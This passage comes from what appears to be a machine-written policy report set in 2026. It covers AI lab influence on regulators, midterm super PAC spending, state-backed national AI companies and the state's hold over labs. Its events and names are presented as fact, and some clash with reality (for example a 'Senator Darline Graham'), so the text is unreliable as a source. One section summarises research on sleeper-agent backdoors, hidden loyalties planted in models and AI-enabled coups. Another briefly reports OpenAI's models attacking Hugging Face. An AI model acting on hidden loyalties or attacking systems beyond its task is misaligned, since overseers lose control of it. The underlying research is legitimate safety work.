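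Groups other than labs could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could press a central regulator to protect them. It adds that capture can happen without corruption.

### What would prove it

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think people allege regulatory capture far more often than they prove it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they define capture as regulation that an industry deliberately and repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own.

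To meet their standard, a researcher must state what the public interest is in a form that evidence could refute. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, that the industry deliberately worked for this change, and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that a company had a motive or benefited is not enough.

Scholars have often skipped these steps when citing an 1892 letter by the railroad lawyer Richard Olney as evidence that the railroads captured the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that regulated the industry, predicting that the commission would satisfy the public while supervising the railroads in name only. As Carpenter and Moss note, the letter is evidence only that one interested observer expected capture. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board,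 the R Street Institute's main example of bad regulation, does not fully meet their standard. They think it probably comes closer than any other American agency, but find it hard to prove what part the airlines played in the outcome.

The public interest is the hardest element to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining it by the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This definition is hard to apply to frontier AI because Congress has passed no law that governs it. The California and New York laws are the nearest substitute.

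Capture can make rules stricter or weaker. Established companies may want expensive requirements that keep out new competitors, which was economists' main worry in the 1970s. They may also want to weaken or remove rules that cost them money, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. A common method is federal preemption of stricter state laws. In the 1990s and 2000s, for example, federal banking agencies exempted national banks from state mortgage laws.

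Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or an entirely new system, while weak capture only reduces the benefits of regulation. They suspect weak capture is common. If so, evidence that labs had influenced a safety law would usually be a reason to repair the law rather than repeal it.

### The money in the 2026 elections

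AI companies and a small group of executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the spending went through two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

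| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife; the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Aim | A light national framework that replaces state AI laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Reported midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
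| New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published soon after the vote. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes Leading the Future as a main committee, one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run issue ads without naming its donors.

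Money linked to the two labs therefore went to opposing sides, though from different kinds of donors. Anthropic itself supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future's money came from OpenAI's president and from investors, including a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. Both labs stress that they are independent of the groups, but OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

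Not every donor is named in public records. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis of Federal Election Commission records described in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Public First's side also took millions from undisclosed donors.

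#### What the money bought

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, was Leading the Future's main target, and he lost his Democratic primary in June. Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent against him, so his defeat does not prove the industry's power. Leading the Future also lost donations over the race. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

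Leading the Future's record of 41 wins is less impressive than it looks because the network mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny. Most of the network's candidates in close races lost, according to WIRED reporting relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The largest failure was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. The network and a linked group spent $4.8 million there on Republican Senator Darline Graham, who lost, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

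Few of the winners promised voters anything about AI, because the advertisements were often about other subjects. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that an affiliate of Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while an advertisement in Texas promoted a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Some winners have already disappointed their backers. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

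Elon Musk spent far more than both networks combined, putting more than $445 million into the election, according to NDTV Profit. Musk controls xAI, but he has many political aims besides AI policy, so his donations are poor evidence of an attempt to capture AI regulators. He also got little for his money in Texas, where he spent roughly $224 million and Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Donations that large may still give a donor access to officials.

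### Whether the labs have captured anyone

Leading the Future's nonprofit has openly opposed state AI rules and urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. This evidence of intent satisfies the part of Carpenter and Moss's standard that investigators usually find hardest to meet, since they rarely have both a public statement of what an industry wants and a record of its spending to get it.

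Leading the Future has tried to change policy and, on the evidence so far, has failed. By early December, Congress had not overridden state AI laws. The next House will also include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado and won with Public First's help.

New York offers a stronger case. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After technology companies and investors lobbied heavily to weaken the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that cut the fines by 90% and removed the ban.

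But Hochul had other reasons to weaken the bill. She wanted New York's law to resemble California's, and Trump was threatening to challenge state AI laws in court. The final law also kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's. Carpenter measures the public interest by the enacted statute, and the bill was not yet law when its critics changed it. The episode is consistent with weak, corrosive capture, but lobbying before a governor signs a bill is also a normal part of democratic politics.

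The clearest federal example is the shorter review period in the June executive order, which the president adopted soon after calls from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others. Both men control companies that the longer review would have delayed. But nobody has shown that the public needed the longer review, which was voluntary in any case. The same government soon restricted Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry controls its overseers.

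One lab might instead capture officials and use them against another. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million this election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns, and OpenAI won classified Pentagon work just as the government was excluding Anthropic. This evidence doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. OpenAI benefited and had a motive, but no public evidence shows that it brought about the exclusion. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next release.

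#### What the standard could miss

A lab can also win by blocking legislation. A federal AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so a group needs to persuade far fewer people to stop a bill than to pass one. Carpenter and Moss look for a shift in policy, which a bill that dies in committee doesn't produce. They accept that their demanding standard may miss some cases because they think false accusations of capture are the more common error.

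The conflict between the labs reduces the risk of capture only on issues where they disagree. Public First might win strict rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow, which would be the older kind of capture that protects established firms. Both networks are also keen promoters of AI. If the labs share an interest in cheap electricity, quick data center permits or protection from lawsuits, neither network has a reason to pay for ads opposing them.

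Voters may provide a better check. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of them said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centers. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected lawmakers is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency acting without voters' consent. By that reasoning, an obscure federal ruling that exempts labs from a state law would be the more worrying sign.

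### Companies with the powers of a state

A company that could ignore the government would not need to capture it. In *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that technology companies were approaching this position. He said the largest had become geopolitical powers because they, rather than governments, set the rules of digital space. In January 2021, after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters, all without orders from any official.

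Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, replied that states still control territory and armed forces and can tax or regulate these companies when they choose. The events of 2026 mostly support Walt. A company that refuses to serve someone, even a president, is using its control over terms of use. Anthropic used that control when it rejected the Pentagon's contract terms, yet it shut down Fable 5 within hours of a written order. Bremmer's *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025) warns of a fusion of technology companies' power with the state's, which is closer to capturing the state than to rivaling it.

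#### The East India Company

The English East India Company held far more of a state's powers than any technology firm has. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let it build forts, mint coins, run courts and make war. The Crown granted these powers because letters to India took months and the company was paying for its own soldiers.

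The East India Company became a territorial power after its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there, which paid for more soldiers. By the early 1800s it had about 200,000, roughly twice as many as the British army. It also had political support in Britain, where many members of Parliament owned its shares.

The company lost these powers over almost a century. In 1772 it was close to bankruptcy and asked the government for a loan, which Parliament granted with conditions. The India Act of 1784 put its political decisions under a board of ministers. Its charter expired every 20 years, and Parliament used the renewals to end its Indian monopoly in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. Much of its Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and the Crown took over its territory and troops the next year.

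The company shows that a private firm can govern millions of people, but it is a poor precedent for a firm defeating its own government. It conquered weakened Indian states and never tried to fight Britain. Distance protected it from London, while American labs keep their staff and much of their computing power within reach of the police. The company's history also shows that a state can be slow to take back powers it has given away, even from a company that needs its money. Eighty-five years passed between the first serious regulation and the Crown's takeover.

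### How AI might help a small group seize power

A general who wants to overthrow a government has always needed soldiers who will obey, and an elected leader who wants to become a dictator has always needed officials who will carry out illegal orders. Their ability to refuse protects against coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper from Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection in several ways.

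Designers might make AI workers loyal to the head of an organization. If those workers replaced soldiers, officials or a lab's researchers, the leader would no longer depend on human cooperation. When OpenAI's employees revolted over donations by its president, Brockman, they could make him change his plans because the company needs them. A lab that ran on AI workers could ignore such objections.

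Someone with access to a model's training could also give it hidden loyalties, so that it behaved normally in tests while secretly serving them. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalties on. The danger would be greatest once the armed forces relied on such systems, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

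Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. A lab's leaders could keep their newest model to themselves and use many copies of it to plan strategy, attack computer networks, design weapons or persuade the public, while everyone else had much weaker models.

#### Evidence on hidden loyalties

Experiments have tested parts of the hidden-loyalty scenario. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The experiment showed that a developer can plant hidden behavior that standard safety training does not reliably remove, though inserting flaws on a signal is much simpler than plotting on a particular person's behalf.

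Auditors can sometimes find a loyalty planted in a model. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, four teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. An official who tests a lab's product from outside would therefore have a poor chance of finding a planted loyalty, which is a good argument for giving independent evaluators much deeper access.

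#### Who could do it

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider coups by heads of state as well as by company leaders. A lab's leaders are best placed to plant hidden loyalties in AI models because they control training, while a president is better placed to demand obedient AI soldiers because the armed forces already answer to him. Their analysis therefore gives no simple reason to prefer state control over private control. They recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit the models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions.

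Having several labs would help, for the reasons Hadshar and Davidson gave against merging the Western projects. Forethought adds that a president can closely follow only so many projects, so several labs would probably stay more independent of the president than one would.

All these scenarios require AI that does what the plotters want. Labs do not yet have that much control over their models, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed. An executive who planned a coup with such poorly controlled AI would be taking an enormous personal risk, though better alignment methods would reduce it.

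### The first AGI developer as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if one project got so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. The first project to build AGI would decide whose instructions the system ultimately obeys, most obviously those of its own governing board. If the AGI then quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the project might automate most of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a competing system. It would then have become a world government without anyone having planned it, and it could choose whether to give back some of its power.

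The argument depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how much a project can do without outside suppliers. Forethought calls the scenario speculative and presents the note as unfinished work. If several labs stay within months of each other, as Amodei says they usually are, or if new chips and factories take years to build, others would have time to respond.

A private company is the least likely kind of project to end up in this position. Its government starts with far more military power, can monitor the company, and can take it over when it becomes dangerously strong. No one has that kind of power over a government, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. The note therefore predicts that a private AGI project would probably become a government project anyway, in a hurry and without foreign partners. It argues that the possibility of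 a world government makes a project led by several democracies more attractive, because a company's chief executive could outmaneuver the board and rule alone. It does not claim that such a project would be best all things considered.

Forethought's reason for doubting a corporate world government is convincing only if officials notice the danger and want to act, and a captured government might do neither. The two forecasts are connected because a lab that could never overpower the state might still persuade officials to leave it alone until it was too late to intervene.

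### The state's hold on the labs

In 2026, the American government has several independent ways to stop a lab. If a lab captured the government, these powers would still exist but go unused, while capable AI might make them less effective.

| Means of control | What the state can do now | Effect of capture | What capable AI might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Send police or troops into labs that have only security guards | Leaders decline to give the order | Drones and robots might obey whoever controls their software |
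| Courts | Order compliance, freeze assets and jail executives | Officials bring no cases | A lab could act before a judge rules |
| Chips | Restrict sales and direct supplies to other buyers | Officials favor one lab | Better software could need fewer chips |
| Power | Refuse permits or cut electricity to a data center | Officials grant permits without conditions | Very little until a lab can build its own supply |
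| Sites | Enter and close large buildings at known addresses | Officials stop inspecting | Copies of a model could run abroad |

To rival the government, a lab would have to overcome most of these constraints at once. If it moved its weights overseas, for example, it would still need a data center there, which would be subject to the host country's police. Chips are a particularly strong constraint because labs buy them from other companies, which depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. Even a superintelligent system would need time to replace that supply chain, so a lab looks very unlikely to rival the government as long as the government is paying attention and willing to act.

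The state's hold on force and the courts is less secure than it appears, because software can change faster than factories. If the armed forces put one lab's models into their weapons and command systems, the president's orders would pass through that lab's software before reaching the soldiers or machines that carry them out. If that software were secretly loyal to the lab, this would matter more than anything the lab could build for itself. The military can reduce this danger by buying from several labs and keeping people in charge of essential decisions.

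Capturing the state faces fewer physical obstacles than rivaling it, because a lab would not have to overcome the police, the courts or its dependence on the power grid. The main obstacles in 2026 were political. Labs wanted different laws, voters distrusted AI, and the administration was willing to punish a lab it disliked. These obstacles would weaken if one lab bought or outlasted the others, or if the leading labs agreed on what they wanted from Washington.

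## State-backed AI companies outside the United States

Few governments have to worry that a domestic lab could overpower them, because most have no frontier lab. Their officials fear depending on American or Chinese labs. Several governments have responded by backing a national champion, a nominally commercial company that a state favors with money, contracts or protection for strategic reasons. These governments and their companies mostly work as partners, so their relations could preview how Washington and its labs will settle theirs.

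### How a state makes a champion

Governments back AI companies in four main ways. A state fund or development bank can buy shares, usually alongside private investors. The government can buy or rent chips and let the company use them cheaply. It can also guarantee contracts, so that the company has revenue before it can win customers in an open market. Finally, ministers can block foreign takeovers. In France, for example, an investor from outside the European Union needs approval to exceed 25% of the voting rights in a company that works on sensitive technologies, including AI.

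Takeover protection costs the state almost nothing and gives it a veto only over who owns the company. The other three instruments give officials something to withdraw. None of the four automatically lets officials decide what the company trains or releases.

France has backed a national computer company before. In the mid-1960s, General Electric took over the country's main computer maker, Machines Bull, and the US government refused to let France buy American supercomputers for its nuclear weapons program. Charles de Gaulle's government responded with the Plan Calcul, which merged smaller firms into a company called CII and supported it with subsidies and government orders. CII had a dependable customer in the state but never came close to matching IBM. About a decade later, the government merged it into a joint venture with the American company Honeywell.

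| Case | Main owners | What the state gives | What the state gets | Rights the state holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, France | Founders and private investors | Some capital, military orders, takeover screening | Models it can run on its own machines | A veto over foreign control |
| G42, United Arab Emirates | Emirati state-linked investors, with American minority holders | Capital, energy, land and diplomacy | Data centers and American chips | Nearly all, over G42's own models |
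| Humain, Saudi Arabia | The kingdom's sovereign fund | Capital, energy and contracts | Data centers and Arabic models | All, over Humain's own models |
| Korean model contest | Private companies such as LG and SK Telecom | Chips, data and research support | Openly available Korean models | Rules on how contestants train, and who stays in |
| UK Sovereign AI | Private shareholders of startups | Up to £500 million, computing and early orders | Minority stakes and domestic suppliers | An investor's influence and a veto over some takeovers |

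### Five champions

#### Mistral

Mistral is the strongest European contender. In September 2026, it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Mistral sammelt 3 Milliarden Euro für KI-Expansion ein* (2026), which describes the round as the largest equity round by a European technology company. Samsung led the round. Public money came from Luxembourg and the EU's Scaleup Europe Fund, which the private firm EQT manages. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, had invested in earlier rounds.

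Mistral's largest strategic shareholder is the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which paid €1.3 billion for 11% of the company in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). ASML also received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which advises the company.

Mistral AI has so many American, Asian and Gulf investors that Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française*, asks how far the "French champion" still controls its own capital. But the shareholders' votes matter more than their nationality, and French law would let the government stop any non-European shareholder from taking control.

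The French state's most valuable right is to use Mistral's models itself. In January 2026, the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets all its services, and some public research bodies, use them on French infrastructure. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders but does not itself commit the buyer to spending a large sum.

Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models. A ministry that has downloaded them can keep using them even if the company changes its policy or a foreign government intervenes, which users of Fable 5 could not do. But publication weakens the state's control, because neither the French government nor Mistral can recall a model that anyone can copy. France has gained independence from suppliers but has shown much less interest in being able to block a release.

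#### G42 and MGX

Abu Dhabi's rulers can direct the money and research of G42, which builds data centers and AI systems, without a golden share or a new law. They can do this because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, chairs the company, and the sovereign fund Mubadala owns part of it. Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an investment company that G42 and Mubadala founded in 2024.

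Americans also have a say in G42. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024 and took a board seat, after G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The US and Emirati governments supported the deal with a security agreement. G42 is also building Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data center that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The Emirates supply the site, power and capital, but hosting OpenAI's models would not give them authority over what OpenAI trains or releases.

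#### Humain

Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 and chairs it. The company belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which has planned to sell a significant minority stake to the state oil company Aramco. The sale would have little effect on who controls Humain, because the state controls both the fund and Aramco.

Humain comes closest to the nationalization row of the six-rights comparison, because the Saudi state holds every right over the models Humain trains, though it did not have to seize anything to get them. Humain's best-known model, ALLaM, specializes in Arabic. The company depends on other companies for most of its technology, and much of its plan is to run data centers with American partners, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and xAI.

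#### South Korea's contest

South Korea lets private companies compete for state support. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, Upstage and NC AI, to build "sovereign" foundation models. It offered them chips, data and help with hiring as part of a program worth about 530 billion won ($390 million). The ministry planned to review the teams every six months and eventually keep two. It asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models and to make their work widely available.

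The first review, in January 2026, removed two teams. NC AI scored too low, and Naver, the country's largest internet company, lost its place because its model used a component with weights from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. A month later, the ministry added the startup Motif Technologies.

Korean officials used their money to influence how a model was made, which is a form of power over research direction. But Naver remained free to train and sell whatever it wanted without the subsidy. Losing its place in the contest embarrassed Naver and deprived it of some chip time, but expulsion could be much more serious for a smaller company, such as the startup Upstage.

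#### The United Kingdom's Sovereign AI program

The British government has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, chaired by the venture capitalist James Wise, that supports domestic companies. Startups can also apply for time on public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which runs on more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. The government has promised to be a first customer for up to £100 million of products from British makers of AI hardware. A 2021 law lets ministers block or unwind takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds.

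That law came seven years too late to apply to Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, the most important British lab. Google DeepMind is still based in London, but its American parent owns the models and decides when to release them. The Sovereign AI program spreads its money across smaller companies and has no general-purpose model that could replace Gemini.

British officials probably learn more about frontier AI from the AI Security Institute, the government body that helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. This testing gives them early knowledge of American models without the government owning a share in the companies. But it depends on the labs' consent, and the institute cannot order an American lab to delay a release.

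### How far behind they are

The company Artificial Analysis combines ten tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and other tasks into its Intelligence Index. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with about 50 points. LG's K-EXAONE scored 32, K2 Think V2 scored in the mid-20s, and Mistral Large 3 scored about 23. K2 Think V2 comes from a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi that developed the first K2 Think with G42.

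K-EXAONE thus scored less than two-thirds as high as the leader, against a Korean target of 95%. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because index points are not a natural unit and newer models have since appeared, but a gap this wide is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the tests. The index is a poor guide to ALLaM because it does not test Arabic.

#### Chips and clouds

All five programs rely on American chip designs. Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data center outside Paris that would use Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times, and has also committed €1.2 billion to a site in Sweden. Owning a data center protects Mistral if an American cloud company wants to end a contract, but a US export rule could still stop the next delivery of chips.

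This dependence affects the Gulf states most. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. A year later, it issued a wider rule on advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November and requires a license for chips going to the Emirates unless everyone in the transaction is on a preapproved list (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Washington can therefore choose which Emirati companies grow quickly without owning any of them.

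An agreement with Qatar four days later followed the same approach. The US will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Only 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The other 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. QAI and the American companies must control physical and remote access and check their customers' identities, and US officials will monitor them.

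American operators could end up running two-thirds of the computing power in a Qatari national program. Qatar gets jobs, a better chance of serving local customers, and some protection against being cut off from the American supply chain, but it also gives a foreign government ongoing information about its most important data centers.

#### Capital

The European and Korean programs lack the money that the Gulf states have. PitchBook estimated in June that Mistral had raised about $4 billion since its founding, compared with $186 billion for OpenAI and $161 billion for Anthropic (ServerNews, *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*). Mistral's September round brought its total to more than $7 billion. The round valued the company at about 2% of OpenAI's autumn valuation.

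The entire British fund equals roughly four days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. It can keep a promising startup alive for years, and may be well spent, but it cannot pay for a series of frontier training runs.

#### Talent

Money would not be enough on its own, because experienced researchers are scarce and can move. Mistral's three founders gained their experience at American-owned labs, one at Google DeepMind and two at Meta. Their return helped France a great deal, but it also shows that Europeans have had to join such labs to work on the largest models. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated that South Korea lost more AI specialists than it gained in 2024.

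A state with a weak lab has to treat its best researchers carefully, because they could leave for California if it forced the company into secret work or replaced the founders with officials. The state would then own little more than chips and an aging model.

### Gulf money in American labs

The Gulf funds have also bought stakes in labs that their own companies cannot match. MGX joined Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in 2026, according to The National, and has invested in OpenAI and xAI as well. Qatar's sovereign fund has backed Anthropic and xAI. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. SpaceX took over xAI shortly afterward, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares.

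These stakes give foreign states a claim on profits from AGI if American companies build it, but little formal control. Anthropic's founders hold most of its votes, and US law lets a federal committee review even small foreign investments that come with a board seat or access to sensitive technology.

State investors without formal control can still influence a lab that hopes they will invest again. In an internal memo that leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that he wanted Gulf money without giving investors control, but admitted that the prospect of later investment could give them "soft power" and make their requests harder to refuse. This risk was greatest when the labs urgently needed private capital. Anthropic can now sell shares to the public, which makes any one fund easier to replace, but the Gulf states also offer sites and electricity, which public investors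 cannot provide.

Abu Dhabi's money and American chips make each side somewhat dependent on the other, but the United States has much the stronger position. If Washington cut off G42's supply of chips, it could upset an investor in three American labs. But if Abu Dhabi sold its shares in protest, other investors would probably buy them, whereas G42 could not find a comparable supply of chips elsewhere.

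### How China steers its labs

China is the best example of how a powerful state treats labs much closer to the frontier. Its leading developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are private companies. The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach "state steering" and argues that China has less need than the United States to nationalize a lab, because officials already have many other ways to direct it.

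Licensing is the Chinese government's most visible form of control over AI companies. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their models with regulators before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. Officials can also decide who uses state-funded computing clusters, tell state-owned enterprises whose products to buy, and send instructions through Communist Party channels inside companies. In 2021, a state-backed fund took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats, so small shareholdings can have a political purpose in China too.

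China already meets the stricter test for soft nationalization. The state has lasting authority over public releases inside the country, though private shareholders own the labs. This authority has gaps, since Chinese companies regularly publish weights that people abroad can download.

Beijing has a reason to stop short of seizing AI labs. The Cairo Review argues that a seized lab might lose its best engineers and slow down because its managers would have to answer to officials. A 2025 law promises support for private business, and government plans emphasize researchers' pay and access to computing. China might use harsher measures if an indispensable lab defied it, a lab moved its computing or capital abroad, a model caused a serious incident, there was a threat of war over Taiwan, or American labs pulled dangerously far ahead. Even then, the essay predicts that Beijing would tighten licenses,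 deepen party involvement and compel labs to give the government access before it resorted to expropriation.

The essay is one analyst's reading of a secretive system, and it relies heavily on official statements. The analyst also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence services, but gave no public proof. If the official was right, the Chinese government's steering extends further than the essay suggests, although ownership would still be private.

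### America's "national champions"

The United States has adopted the term "national champions" without most of the state backing it implies. On 15 November 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to give that title to more than two dozen AI companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters relayed the report in *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'* but could not immediately verify it. The plan aimed to help the companies win foreign customers who might otherwise buy from Chinese rivals such as Huawei, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*.

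The next day, the Commerce Department selected 33 groups of companies for its American SI Exports Program. Nineteen companies lead the groups, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake (The Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). Each group had to offer a complete package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. Stan (2026) writes in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu".

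The benefits look modest under the official rules, set out in a Federal Register notice (2026). A chosen group may get help from US officials in approaching foreign governments, priority in export license reviews, and referrals to federal lenders. The government does not promise that a group will get a license, loan or contract, and the groups remain subject to antitrust law. The notice includes no request for shares, board seats or a say over future models.

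In this notice, a "National Champion Enterprise" is a foreign company that supplies the main hardware or the models in an American package sold in the company's home country. This is almost the opposite of what the Journal described. Mistral could in principle receive the title for a package sold in France, but OpenAI could not.

This program transfers none of the six rights to the state. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that the industry would pursue anyway. In that case, the label would mainly be free advertising. Faster licensing could matter more, because officials could later slow it for a company that displeased them. Anthropic was on the reported list even though the Pentagon still called it a supply-chain risk. The US government's stake in Intel is much closer to the champion model used elsewhere.

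### Whether partnership is a general forecast

The five programs support the forecast that states behind the frontier will partner with their AI companies. These governments offer capital, computing or customers to companies that badly need them, and have little reason to seize a lab whose models trail the American ones. Gulf states control Humain and G42 much more tightly, but both companies look abroad as the others do because they still need American suppliers.

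The American labs need much less state support. Anthropic and OpenAI can each raise more money in one funding round than France or Britain has offered its whole AI sector, and their models are powerful enough to worry the officials who would be their partners. This makes the government more interested in control and the companies better able to resist it. China, the nearest comparison to the United States, has chosen to steer its AI companies rather than seize them or work with them as equal partners.

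Governments' partnerships with AI companies could also be temporary. France has not claimed authority over Mistral's releases, but it has never had to decide what to do about a Mistral model that could break into a hospital's network. The armed forces ministry would view publishing Mistral's weights very differently if they were the most dangerous in the world.

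## How one arrangement can turn into another

The arrangements forecasters expect in the United States could be as temporary as France's partnership with Mistral. A lab might be a defense contractor in 2027 and part of a government consortium in 2028. Marsh complains in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that people who propose institutions for building AGI rarely discuss how a country would enter or leave them.

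A crisis, dependence on a single lab, a financial collapse or a defeat in court could each move some of the six rights between companies and the state.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grows like a ratchet. His *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009) divides the process into five phases. Government grows slowly in normal times, expands fast when a frightened public demands action, and then runs its new programs while the crisis lasts. Afterward it gives up some of its new powers, and normal growth resumes from a higher level than the old trend would have reached. The retreat is incomplete because people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win one, and every emergency program has officials, legislators and companies that gain from it.

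Energy policy fits the thesis. President Nixon created the Federal Energy Office during the oil crisis of 1973. In 1974 it became the Federal Energy Administration, with its own statute, and in 1977 it became part of the Department of Energy, which now runs the Genesis Mission.

Military conscription is a poor fit because Americans faced no draft from 1919 to 1939, after the government had drafted men in the First World War. But the Supreme Court's wartime decision upholding conscription remained a precedent, and Congress brought the draft back in 1940. A government can stop using a power and keep the legal right to resume it, much as the Commerce Department did when it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5.

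Higgs strongly opposes large government, and his thesis is hard to test. He measures the "true size" of government by an index of its size, scope and power that exists only as a sketch, so nobody can calculate how much an agency would have grown without a crisis. The F. A. Hayek Program adds that in his framework a crisis alone does not produce permanent growth, because public ideology can restrain it. Applied to the labs, the thesis suggests that the state would keep some emergency control after an AI crisis, but it doesn't indicate which rights.

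His more useful point here is that officials have little time to design emergency measures, so they often adopt existing plans. Much of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, consisted of provisions that the Justice Department had long wanted. In an AI emergency, officials could likewise adopt the bills before Congress in 2026 on blocking or shutting down models, or the 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project.

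### A contractor that nobody can replace

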